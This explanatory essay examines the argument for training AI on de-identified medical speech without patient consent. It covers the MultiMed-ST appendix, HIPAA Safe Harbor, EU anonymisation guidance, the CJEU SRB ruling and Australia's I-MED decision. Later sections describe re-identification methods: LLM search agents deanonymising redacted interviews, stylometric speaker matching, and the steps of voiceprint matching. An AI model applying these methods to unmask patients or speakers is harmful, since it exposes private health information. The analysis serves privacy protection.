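# Training AI on De-identified Medical Speech Without Patient Consent: The Argument, the Law and the Precedents

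## Medical speech data and the argument for using them without consent

Medical speech data are recordings of patients, clinicians or callers speaking in a health setting or about health, and any transcripts of those recordings. Developers use them to train programs that write up a consultation, translate between a doctor and a patient who share no language, or detect signs of illness in a voice. Researchers who make such recordings often ask the speakers for consent first. Some argue that they don't need to, and *MultiMed-ST* (Le-Duc, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical speech translation, gives a short version of this argument in an appendix.

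### What the recordings hold

Consultations are the richest source of medical speech and the most private. In a single visit, a patient may discuss symptoms, medicines, money, marriage and fears, and the recording may also include a relative in the room. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (2025) uses 174 consultations from rheumatology and from obstetrics and gynaecology at Duke University's health system. Ambient scribes, programs that record a visit and draft the clinical note, now capture this kind of speech during routine care.

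In dictation, only the clinician speaks, but the medical facts are about the patient. Emergency calls can also include bystanders, and people on the line are panicked and have no time to read a consent form. *MultiMed* (Le-Duc, Phan and colleagues, 2024) cites research on using speech recognition in emergency services to help detect strokes. Follow-up calls are calmer. *WER is Unaware* (2025) examines 21 in which a software agent questioned patients after cataract surgery.

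In a speech test, the patient talks in order to be recorded. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) describes a Chinese dataset of 244 people, 128 of them with a cleft palate, who repeat sentences after a clinician. Even here, each session opens with questions about name and age, details that anyone hiding the speaker's identity would have to cut. The remaining large source is public health videos, which are lectures, interviews and television programmes in which people talk about illness to an audience.

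Developers of speech recognisers want only the words from a clip. They give a model the clip and its correct transcript, and adjust the model until it assigns a high probability to the right words. A speaker-recognition system learns from the same clip what distinguishes one voice from others, and reduces it to a voiceprint, a numerical summary that a computer can use to recognise the speaker. For a diagnostic system, developers pair the audio with a diagnosis or a questionnaire score, and the model learns which features of the speech are associated with the disease. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets* (Mancini, Tanevska et al., 2024) discusses one example, DAIC-WoZ, a set of interviews on which many groups have trained models to detect depression.

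One recording can serve all of these purposes. Le-Duc (2024) labelled *VietMed*, a Vietnamese dataset for medical speech recognition, so that others could also use the clips to recognise speakers and accents. Someone who would happily let developers train a transcription program on their words may feel differently about the use of their voiceprint or the tremor in their voice.

### Ways of asking, and of not asking

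According to Mancini and colleagues, a person gives informed consent when they receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Under specific consent, they agree to one described study, such as training a particular transcription model. Under broad consent, they agree to a range of future research that has not yet been specified. Under an opt-out, researchers use the data unless the person objects, so someone who never heard of the scheme is treated as having agreed.

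One way to use patient data without any consent is to obtain a waiver for a particular study from an ethics committee, which American institutions call an institutional review board. The University of California, Irvine's board waived consent for *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), along with the separate authorisation required by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This let the researchers compare an ambient scribe's drafts of nearly 100,000 sections of clinical notes with the clinicians' final versions. They used text rather than audio, but the drafts came from conversations in a clinic.

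The other way is to conclude that the data no longer identify anyone, so there is no longer a duty to ask for consent. That conclusion depends on what was done to the recording, and people use several terms for that processing rather loosely.

Suppose a woman leaves a message at a clinic: "This is Anna Reiter, from Lindach. I run the bakery by the station, and since I fell on Sunday my left hand won't stop shaking."

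If a clinic removes Anna Reiter's name from her file, saves the file as P-0417, and keeps a list linking that code to her name, the file is pseudonymised. Most people who open it will not know who she is, but anyone with the list can identify her.

If someone also removes the village, the day and perhaps the bakery to the standard a given law sets, the file is de-identified under that law. Some risk of re-identification may remain, because a neighbour who hears the clip could recognise the voice, or could identify the speaker from the bakery alone if the clip still mentions it.

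Anonymous data are data that nobody could link to Anna Reiter by any means reasonably likely to be used, and EU data protection law does not apply to them. A table showing that forty callers reported a tremor after a fall is probably anonymous, but a clip that still contains her voice is much harder to call anonymous. The labels also overlap, so the same file can count as de-identified in one country and pseudonymised in another.

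### The argument in five premises

Most of the MultiMed-ST paper is about translation. The team took transcribed recordings in Vietnamese, English, German, French and Mandarin Chinese, had Google's language model Gemini translate the transcripts, corrected the output by hand, and released 290,000 samples. In the appendix, Le-Duc and colleagues argue from five premises that researchers may, in certain circumstances, use medical speech without patients' explicit consent.

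1. The data are de-identified. Researchers remove or mask every identifying detail, so that nobody can trace a recording to a person. That is a factual claim. The legal claim attached to it is that HIPAA no longer protects such data, so that researchers have no legal obligation to obtain consent.
2. The public benefits. Translation systems help patients and clinicians who share no language, and asking each person would delay them. Both points are factual. It is a moral claim that the gain to society outweighs the need for each person's consent.
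3. Consent is impracticable. The collections are large and may span years, some of the speakers are out of reach, and the cost could be prohibitive, above all for legacy data, meaning recordings from the past. These are factual claims. Whether such difficulty excuses researchers from asking is a legal question and a moral one.
4. There are precedents. Population studies, epidemiology and biobanks (stores of human samples kept for research) often use de-identified data without individual consent. This is a factual claim about the history of research. To add that speech is no different is to make a moral and legal comparison.
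5. Researchers are open about what they do. They publish the purpose, methods and intended outcomes of their work. Whether they did so is a matter of fact; that openness builds trust and keeps them accountable is partly factual and partly moral.

The moral half of the second premise has the least support. Le-Duc and colleagues write that the collective gain is "often considered to outweigh" individual consent, but they report this opinion without defending it.

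The argument depends mostly on its first premise. The fourth premise also depends on it, because the authors liken speech datasets to biobanks only on condition that the same principles of de-identification govern both. The authors set a high standard by describing the data as impossible to trace. Such data would be anonymous, and HIPAA requires less than that, so a dataset could comply with the law and still not meet the authors' standard.

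If the first premise fails, the argument depends on the second and third. These resemble the grounds on which ethics committees grant waivers, but a committee has to weigh them, and researchers cannot grant themselves a waiver. The fifth premise cannot replace any of the others, because publishing a method informs the paper's readers, and few of the people recorded are likely to be among them.

### Whose voices are in MultiMed-ST

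The speech comes from MultiMed, a dataset that much of the same team had released a year earlier. It contains about 150 hours of audio, some 109 of them in English, from professional medical channels on YouTube. The material includes lectures, podcasts, news, documentaries and workshops. Patients are one of six kinds of speaker, along with doctors, lecturers, hosts, podcasters and broadcasters. Someone who read only the appendix might think the recordings came from a doctor's surgery. *MedMosaic* (2026), a later benchmark for medical audio, lists the set as "real-world medical conversations", a phrase from the MultiMed paper.

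In that earlier paper, Le-Duc and colleagues defend the collection by arguing that the speakers knew they were being filmed, a defense missing from the MultiMed-ST appendix. They write that all participants spoke directly to the camera in videos from reputable national television channels, and that the team left out amateur footage whose subjects might not have known they were being filmed. Le-Duc gives the same account of VietMed. Both papers add legal grounds, drawn mostly from Vietnamese law. The MultiMed paper also refers to "our waiver of data consent", though its passage on consent names no ethics committee that granted one.

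This defence is reasonable for a televised lecture, but it is less clear that it fits every clip. To find French material, the team searched for terms such as "urgence" (emergency) and "consultation médicale". Le-Duc and colleagues say the results range from clean audio to noisy emergency rooms with several speakers, and from calm narration to distressed cries. A person crying out in an emergency room may have signed a broadcaster's release form, but is unlikely to be addressing the camera. VietMed also contains telephone speech, including telemedicine, where there may be no camera. This doesn't prove that anyone in either dataset was unaware of being recorded, but the authors' own description of the material does not support a claim as strong as "in all cases".

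VietMed's de-identification carefully removes identifying words but does not disguise the voices. Le-Duc cut names, home towns, employers, contact details and identity numbers, reduced the audio to telephone quality, and split it into clips of at most thirty seconds. Le-Duc also shuffled the unlabelled clips, about half a million, so that nobody could piece a conversation together. The labelled part, however, keeps a code for each speaker, along with their gender, accent, role and the group of diseases under discussion. While the source videos stay online, perhaps showing a speaker's face and name, the labelled data look more like pseudonymised data than untraceable data.

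Tracing a speaker would probably do little harm in this case, since the speaker has already told the same things to a television audience. This also makes the dataset a weak test of the argument. In a private consultation, the patient talks to one clinician in confidence about their own body, so re-identification would reveal something that had not been public. A hospital with an archive of recorded visits cannot argue, as the MultiMed team could, that the speakers chose an audience. Yet the conclusion in the MultiMed-ST appendix covers medical speech translation datasets in general and refers to "patients" throughout.

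The third premise also fits the example imperfectly. The team identified 198 speakers in the English and Vietnamese parts, and expects the true total to be much higher. Finding these people years later, in several countries, would be slow. But the channels that published the videos are easy to find, and Le-Duc and colleagues recommend in their discussion of copyright that licences and permissions be obtained where possible. A licence from a channel would settle the copyright but would not by itself mean that the speaker had agreed to the training of a model.

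### Asking first

Many clinical speech projects ask for consent. The Duke team obtained written or electronic consent from patients and clinicians, and in the cleft palate study, adults signed for themselves and parents or guardians signed for children. Practice across the field is harder to judge. Mancini and colleagues surveyed 36 papers presenting speech datasets on mental and neurological disorders and found that 20 reported on informed consent and 10 on measures to protect privacy. Some of the other researchers may have asked for consent without reporting it.

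Another option is to record people pretending to be ill. For *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues* (2026), 325 volunteers signed consent forms and played patients with Lewy-body dementia, heart failure, shoulder pain or angina, using a sheet that described their condition. This avoids exposing anyone's medical history. But 87 per cent of the volunteers were between 18 and 24, and a healthy student acting out dementia can say plausible things but doesn't show the signs of the disease.

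*Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations* (Al Zahidy, Guevara Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers ask real patients for consent to be recorded. Since January 2025, the researchers have filmed visits to the endocrinology division of the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, to build a dataset for AI research. A research staff member, not the clinician, approaches the patient in the examination room with an approved script and takes written consent on a tablet. Patients who return for another visit confirm aloud that they are still comfortable being recorded. Adult companions must also agree, and the staff do not record if one declines or a child is present. Participants can have the recording paused or stopped at any point.

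By August 2025, 35 of 36 eligible clinicians had agreed, as had 212 of the 281 patients whom staff approached (about 75%, against a target of more than half). Sixty-nine patients did not consent, and equipment and workflow problems prevented complete recordings of another 50 visits.

These patients sign something close to broad consent. Mayo may keep the identifiable recordings indefinitely in a research registry for later studies that its review board approves, which may include training AI models. If a patient revokes permission, the team removes the data where feasible, but it cannot recall copies already shared for research. Al Zahidy and colleagues call the final analysis dataset "fully deidentified", with a coded participant number as the only link between video, survey and health record. The identifiable recordings carry the same number, so "pseudonymised" would be more accurate as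 long as Mayo keeps them.

The study is good evidence that a clinic can ask for consent before it records, but it has less bearing on recordings that already exist. Recruitment in one specialty clinic took five research staff, which would be expensive to copy across a health system. If the quarter who did not consent are less trusting or less at ease with technology than the rest, a model trained on the others will have learned from a skewed sample. Al Zahidy and colleagues expect this problem, so they log reasons for refusal and plan to compare the two groups. The entry rules may skew the sample more than the refusals do. The study excluded anyone who needed an interpreter or could not give consent in English, so it did not seek consent from the people whom medical speech translation is meant to help.

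## When the law treats a recording as de-identified

Whether privacy law still protects a medical recording after a clinic edits out identifying details depends on the country, and in Europe also on who holds the file. Suppose the clinic asks Anna Reiter to come in, and records the visit. Dr Brandt greets her by name. She says that she is 61, that she fell on Sunday, that her husband Karl drove her in from Lindach, and that she can no longer carry a tray in the bakery she runs by the station. Her voice shakes slightly. A company that trains speech recognisers wants the recording, and nobody has asked her about it.

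### Two routes in American law

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers, claims clearinghouses and their contractors when they hold health information, spoken or written, that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. It therefore binds a clinic with an archive of recorded visits. Researchers who download public videos usually belong to none of these groups, so HIPAA would not bind them even if they left all the identifying details in.

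Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, describes two ways such a clinic can de-identify its data, Safe Harbor and expert determination. After following either one, the clinic may use or share the data without restriction under HIPAA, although HHS accepts that a very small risk of identification remains. Other rules on research may still apply.

Under Safe Harbor, the clinic must remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household members. These include Anna Reiter's name and Karl's. The clinic must also remove Lindach, because it is smaller than a state, and Sunday, because only the year of a date may stay. Her age can stay, since only ages over 89 need to be grouped. Her work as a baker is harder to judge, because the 18 kinds include any other unique identifying characteristic. HHS gives the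 example of a patient whose record lists her as president of the state university. With the village's name removed, a baker near a station could be one of thousands, so the clinic could probably leave her trade in.

HHS requires recognisable identifiers to be removed wherever they occur, in free text as well as in form fields. For speech, this means that a person or a program has to go through the whole recording. *AegisVox* (2026), a system for de-identifying clinical audio, prompts a language model to mark only Safe Harbor identifiers. The prompt tells the model to ignore a word for a relative unless a name comes with it, and an organisation unless it reveals a place. Under those instructions, the model would mark "Karl" for removal but leave "my husband" and probably the bakery.

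Removing the 18 identifiers is not enough if the clinic has "actual knowledge" that someone could use the rest to identify the patient. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge. Having read research on re-identification does not count, because HHS does not expect a clinic to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. But the clinic does have actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has an algorithm that can identify the patients. A speech company may well own a speaker-recognition system, but to identify Anna Reiter it would also need a recording with her name on it for comparison. If the clinic knew that the company also ran the voice log-in for her bank, it would be hard to argue that Safe Harbor still applied.

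The other route, expert determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to determine and document that there is only a very small risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no number for "very small". It suggests that experts consider whether a feature stays the same over time, how well it distinguishes people, and whether a recipient could find it elsewhere next to a name. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a postcode together single out about 0.04% of US residents. With the full date of birth and a five-digit postcode, the share rises to more than half.

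HHS gives no such figure for voices. A voice is fairly stable and distinguishes people well, so the risk would depend largely on whether named recordings of the patient exist. A patient with a podcast is at more risk than one who has never been on the radio. The risk is also lower if the recording is kept on a locked server instead of a public website. An expert could also use measurements like those in the experimental study *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*. Some experts certify data only for a limited period because technology changes, which seems wise for voices.

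### Whether a recording is a voice print

Safe Harbor's list of 18 identifiers includes "Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". HHS repeats these words in its guidance but never defines a voice print. If an ordinary recording counts as a voice print, no clinic can release a patient's unaltered voice under Safe Harbor, even after removing the names.

Some institutions read the item this way. The University of Arizona (2023) tells researchers that data are de-identified only after the removal of "all voice recordings, and all photographic images". The university's standard for photographs is stricter than the rule, which lists only full-face photographs and comparable images, so its standard for recordings may also reflect caution more than the wording of the law. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) notes that institutions differ in what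 they count as protected health information.

Others read it narrowly. *Audio Recording PHI* (Henry, 2024), a guide on a compliance company's website, counts a voice print as an identifier but does not treat a voice alone as automatically protected. On this reading, a voice print is something a person or program makes from a recording. The history of the term supports this. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), its modern forensic use goes back to a 1962 article by Kersta, who promoted the comparison of spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound over time. Examiners looked at two spectrograms and judged whether the same person had spoken. The Safe Harbor list also gives this reading some support, because it names photographs of faces rather than measurements taken from them, and its drafters could likewise have named voice recordings.

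The narrow reading, oddly, would bar a clinic from releasing a voiceprint but let it release the recording from which anyone can make one. HHS forbids releasing even part of an identifier, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, and a recording reveals far more than that.

A voice might also count as a "unique identifying characteristic", whatever the word "print" means. HHS explains the phrase as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows identification. A clinic could cite *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, which argues that voices are not unique, but a voice can fit HHS's explanation without being unlike every other voice. The lack of a fixed print also doesn't make a voice easier to hide. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, a review of the ethical and legal literature, reports that speakers have no template comparable to other biometric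 data, and that the usual safeguards have proved harder to apply to speech than to faces or irises.

Not all companies that would benefit from the narrow reading believe it. *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups* reports interviews with firms that look for signs of illness in speech. An interviewee at one firm called voice data personally identifiable "in and of itself". An interviewee at another said that full anonymisation might not be possible, and one at a third said that changing the voice would make the recording useless. Under HHS's definition, a clinic has actual knowledge if it has concluded that the remaining information could identify the patient. A clinic whose managers agreed with these interviewees about a particular recording would therefore have trouble relying on Safe Harbor, even if the file contained no voice print.

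The narrow reading probably fits the text better, but it depends on a term the regulator has not defined, so a clinic that relies on it takes a risk. Expert determination is safer for a patient's voice because the expert has to assess the voice itself.

### When the voice is the doctor's

Dr Brandt's name and voice are also on the recording. Safe Harbor covers the identifiers of the patient and the people around her, and HHS states that a clinic need not remove the names of its doctors. By the same reasoning, the doctor's voice is not one of the patient's identifiers, so voice prints are hardly an issue in dictation, where only the doctor speaks. The clinic still has to cut the patient's name and other details from what the doctor says. It also has to consider whether knowing who the doctor is could identify the patient, as it may when only one surgeon performs a rare operation.

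This helps explain how companies can sell medical dictation as compliant with Safe Harbor. Shaip's *HIPAA-Compliant Physician Dictation Audio Data for Healthcare AI*, a catalogue page, advertises 257,977 hours of real dictation from 31 specialties, recorded on telephones, smartphones and other devices. Shaip states that all the files are de-identified and meet HIPAA and Safe Harbor guidelines "along with other global privacy standards". It does not describe how it removed the patients' details, or mention whether patients or doctors agreed. The volumes in the catalogue's table add up to only about 65,000 hours, so either the table omits some recordings or one of the two figures is wrong.

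Shaip's claim about HIPAA is plausible for American dictation, but the only support for it is the vendor's own statement. The table also lists nearly 9,000 hours each of German and French dictation. Meeting the Safe Harbor standard does not establish the status of those recordings under European law, which protects the doctor as well as the patient.

### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It has no list of identifiers to remove. Instead, someone is identifiable if there are means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, explains this test in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft whose details may change. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026),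 the draft updates a 2014 opinion and was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

The EDPB uses "identify" to mean distinguishing someone from other people in a given context, so that they can be treated differently, even if nobody knows their name. One of its examples of an identifying description is "the one with the northern accent". Cutting Anna Reiter's name from the recording would do little to stop people in Lindach from identifying her in this sense.

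The EDPB counts a wide range of means of identification, including hiring someone who can match a voice, if a company could easily do so. The relevant factors are the cost, the time, the other information available, and the technology, including foreseeable advances. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, because identifying the person is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or is against the law. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal ban, and the EDPB accepts such terms only as a supplement to technical measures. It also warns against relying on a company's lack of motive to identify anyone.

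The European test is harder to pass than Safe Harbor. An American clinic can remove the listed identifiers and assume that the recipient has no special skills, unless it knows otherwise. A European clinic may have to consider whether rogue employees, hackers, journalists or the patient's neighbours could identify the patient, depending on who is likely to get the recording, which could be anyone if the clinic publishes it.

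The EDPB offers three criteria for checking a dataset. Data that meet all three count as anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. Anna Reiter's recording does badly on all three.

- **No Record Isolation:** no unique combination of details may belong to a single person. Hardly anyone else will have had the same conversation.
- **No Linkage:** nobody should be able to match the record with other data about the same person. The EDPB expects data to pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information from other contexts. But Anna Reiter has the same voice on her answering machine and in any video in which she speaks.
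- **No Inference:** nobody should be able to use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an individual. Someone who recognises her learns that she has a tremor.

A dataset also counts as anonymous only if nobody in it can be identified. If a thousand speakers are untraceable but one, such as a local celebrity, can be identified, the GDPR covers the whole collection unless the holder treats that speaker's data separately.

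A clinic needs a legal basis to anonymise a recording, even if the anonymisation succeeds, because anonymising is a use of personal data. For health data, it also needs one of the GDPR's special exemptions. The EDPB also tells organisations not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office tests anonymity by imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no knowledge of the individual but wants to identify them. The intruder can use the internet and public records but has no specialist skills such as hacking. Such a person might find the baker from her own words if the clip still mentioned the village. It is less clear whether running a speaker-recognition program still counts as a specialist skill. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and quicker.

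Whether the voice is also biometric data is a separate question, and summaries of the EDPB's 2021 draft guidance on voice assistants differ in emphasis. GRACES community's *EDPB launches public consultation on virtual voice assistants guidelines* (2021) reports that the draft treats voice data as biometric data. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) reports more precisely that using a voiceprint to identify a user involves specially protected biometric data, and that ordinarily only freely given consent can justify that use. On the second account, the purpose matters, because a company that trains a transcription program on Anna Reiter's words is not using her voice to identify her, while one that computes her voiceprint to recognise her later is.

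For a consultation, the difference is smaller than it looks, because information about a patient's health already has special protection. CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021) reports that the same draft also said developers should check that anonymisation makes the voice itself unidentifiable before relying on it, which is a more useful point for clinics.

### One file, two holders

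The clinic keeps the list linking P-0417 to Anna Reiter, and the speech company never sees it. Until recently, it was unclear whether the company could treat such a file as anonymous even though the clinic could not. The EU's highest court addressed the question in September 2025, in a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether it owed them compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each carried a random code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, upheld five complaints that the SRB had not told people Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB challenged the decision in court.

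In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. The Board had sent Deloitte pseudonymised comments and kept the key that linked them to the people who wrote them. The comments remained personal data for the Board. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could not undo the pseudonymisation while the comments were under its control, and if the pseudonymisation actually prevented it from working out who wrote them, including by checking them against other information. The Court did not decide that Deloitte met these conditions.

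The judges also said that if the SRB, or a company in Deloitte's position, passes the data to someone who has the means to identify people, the data are personal for that recipient and indirectly for the sender.

The duty to inform people is stricter still. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that this duty applies when an organisation collects people's data and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The SRB therefore had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

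The EDPB has since applied the ruling to a case close to Anna Reiter's. In that case, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute that decides how to use them. Whether the data are personal for the institute depends on what it could do to identify the patients. If the institute works on the hospital's behalf, the data are personal for both. A company that only drafts the clinic's notes likewise works on the clinic's behalf. If it later uses the recordings to train a product for its own purposes, it can no longer present itself as only the clinic's contractor.

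The ruling could help developers more with transcripts than with recordings. The bank comments were typed, and the only obvious link to the people who wrote them was a code to which Deloitte had no key. A recording contains a second link, the voice, which the clinic cannot keep back in a separate file. A speech company would have to show that it could not realistically match P-0417 with a named recording from elsewhere, which is easier for a small firm with a closed server than for one that holds millions of customers' voices.

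The duty to inform also complicates the argument for use without consent. A clinic that already plans to share recordings when it makes them must tell patients which company, or what kind of company, will receive them. The clinic doesn't need consent to meet this duty, but patients who know about the plan can object. It is less clear how the ruling applies to old recordings, made before anyone thought of training a model.

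### Australia's I-MED decision

In July 2025, the argument gained its first good example of a privacy regulator examining a large transfer of patient data for AI training, made without notice or consent, and letting it stand. The data came from I-MED, Australia's largest medical imaging network, which runs 250 clinics and performs more than six million procedures a year. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave just under 30 million imaging studies, and a similar number of written reports, to Annalise.ai, then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai. Annalise.ai used them to train a diagnostic model.

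Press reports in September 2024 led the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner to make inquiries. Under Australian law, an organisation that wants to use sensitive personal information for a new purpose needs consent unless an exception applies. The Office accepted I-MED's argument that it needed neither consent nor notice because the information was no longer personal.

I-MED had separated the data from its main records and run text-recognition software on the data. It hashed patient numbers, names, addresses and telephone numbers, turning them into strings of characters that do not show the original. It shifted dates at random within a set number of years, grouped unusual values into large cohorts, and blacked out text on the scans, including near their edges.

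The contract barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. Annalise.ai also had to store the data securely and tell I-MED if it received any personal information by mistake. This happened in what the OAIC describes as "a very small number of instances". Annalise.ai reported them, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material.

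Australian law covers information about people who are "reasonably identifiable" in the circumstances. Information is generally not personal if identifying someone from it is technically possible but so impractical that it will almost certainly not happen. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind concluded that I-MED had made the risk low enough, though not zero, and had good governance to support this. She regarded the errors as minor. Safe Harbor would have been stricter on at least one point, since it allows no dates more specific than a year. Australian law gave the contract more weight than the EDPB would, because the OAIC assesses risk in the setting where the data will be used.

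OAIC calls the case an example of good privacy practice, but says this is not an endorsement of I-MED's acts or an assurance that the company complied with the law more broadly. The commissioner can still open an investigation, though OAIC said in its announcement that it had not opened one or compelled anyone to produce documents. Its staff found no identifiable information in samples of the data, but the companies had chosen and supplied those samples. OAIC did not publish the number of errors, and "very small" is hard to interpret when it means out of 30 million studies.

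A more basic objection is that I-MED decided for itself that the data were no longer personal, and patients could not contest this because they did not know. The regulator looked into it only after journalists had written about it, more than two years after the last transfer. Under EU law, the data would have remained personal for I-MED as long as it could link them to patients. I-MED would also have had to tell patients if it already planned to share their scans when it took them.

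Most of I-MED's steps have some equivalent for a recorded consultation, though not all of them work as well.

| I-MED's step | Equivalent for Anna Reiter's recording | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the data from the main records | Copy the audio to a separate system | Nothing specific to speech |
| Scan for text | Transcribe the audio and search the transcript | Names that the software mishears |
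| Hash names and numbers | Hash them in the file's records, and cut or bleep them in the audio | Indirect clues, such as the bakery |
| Shift dates | Shift them in the records, and cut "Sunday" from the audio | References to public events |
| Group unusual values | Give her age as a range | A voice that may sound its age, and any rare illness she describes |
| Black out text on the scan | Cut the passages in which people introduce themselves | Her voice, in every passage where she speaks |

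The contract terms apply easily to speech, but the last step in the table is harder to apply. I-MED could cover the name printed on a scan and keep the medical content. The voice in a recording can't be removed in the same way, because it carries the words and, for a diagnostic system, is also the medical content. Many people would recognise a neighbour's voice within a sentence, while few could pick out her chest X-ray.

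The OAIC's reasoning would apply quite well to transcripts that a clinic had edited with the same care. Developers could use those transcripts alone to train the text-to-text part of a translation system. But a speech recogniser has to learn from audio, and the I-MED decision gives little guidance on whether a clinic may hand over audio.

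## How far speech can be de-identified in practice

The recording of Anna Reiter's visit can identify her through the labels attached to the file, the words she and Dr Brandt say, and her voice. Clinics have long dealt with identifying labels and words in written records, and the tools for removing them are useful but miss some. Disguising the voice takes different tools, and how well they work depends on who is trying to recognise the speaker.

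### Labels on the file

An audio file usually comes with a file name, a date and a row in a table giving the speaker's age, sex and diagnosis. These details can be de-identified by deleting whatever the developer does not need and making the rest less precise. This works well for names and record numbers, but less well for the diagnosis, because a developer of a diagnostic system needs it.

The details left after de-identification can identify someone when combined. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives an example from children's cancer care, where a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together point to one child even after all the usual identifiers are removed. Labels also help anyone trying to match the voice, since knowing the speaker's sex lets them ignore about half of the voices they would otherwise have to compare.

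### Names, clues and habits of speech

To remove spoken names, a program transcribes the recording, timestamps each word, searches the transcript for identifying details, and silences the matching audio. A name that the program transcribes incorrectly stays in the recording, and transcription is least reliable for dialects, children's speech and severely impaired speech, all of which are common in clinics.

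Software can miss identifying details even when a transcript has no errors. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one collection of clinical notes and found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source. Dictionary-based tools found 97%. A clinic therefore can't rely on accuracy measured on somebody else's records.

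For audio, *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* reports a test of CASA, a software agent the researchers built to choose how to anonymise each clinical dataset. They tested it on calls to a psychological crisis line and on the cleft palate recordings. CASA's language model runs on local machines, so the transcripts need not go to an outside company. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines the share of real identifiers a program finds with the share of its findings that are real, and has a maximum of 1. CASA scored 0.861 on the crisis calls and 0.914 on the cleft palate recordings, while a conventional name-finding program scored 0.570 and 0.343. Instructions written for each dataset, such as telling the model to look for names at the start of the cleft palate sessions, helped a good deal.

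These scores count only the details that human annotators had marked as private. They don't measure whether someone could use the other details to identify the speaker, which language models have made much easier.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews in which a scientist discussed published work and had a language model search the web for each publication. The model found the right publication for six of the interviews. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

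Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested a larger group of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed the direct identifiers and gave a search agent a description of each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues note that people who link their accounts are easier to find than most. They also tested 33 of the Anthropic interviews and identified nine scientists, although they had to judge those matches by hand.

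None of these people were patients, and a sore shoulder doesn't usually leave a public record the way a scientist's project leaves a published paper. But patients also talk about their jobs, families and accidents, and some of that information is online. Lermen and colleagues say the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost of identification, which is a factor in the European test.

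Cutting every fact would still leave the speaker's habits of speech. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, tested this on telephone conversations between strangers. They replaced the voices completely by transcribing the speech with a program and having a synthetic voice read it out. A speaker recogniser could no longer match the voices. They then gave the words alone to a program that compares writing styles. To stop it from relying on topic, they paired calls by the same person on different topics, and calls by different people on the same topic. The program could still tell speakers apart, and it did better with more utterances.

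To counter this, they had a language model rewrite the transcript before the synthetic voice read it, which reduced the attack to roughly chance but also changed what people said. GPT-5 cut the average utterance from 9.4 word units to 5.6, and its versions scored about 0.7 on similarity measures where an identical transcript scores 1. This may be acceptable for small talk, but in a consultation "I can't carry a tray any more" and "my hand is weak" are different complaints. If the first is rewritten as the second, the developer's training data no longer records what the patient can't do.

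### How a computer recognises a voice

Speaker recognition usually works in four steps.

1. A developer trains a neural network on recordings of thousands of people, until two recordings of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. Each list is a voiceprint. In the system that Mayo Clinic researchers used for the study described below, it has 192 numbers.
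2. Someone who wants to know who P-0417 is, whom researchers call the attacker, collects recordings with names attached, for example from YouTube, and computes a voiceprint for each.
3. The attacker computes the voiceprint of P-0417 and scores how similar it is to each of the named ones.
4. The attacker chooses a threshold and treats any score above it as a match.

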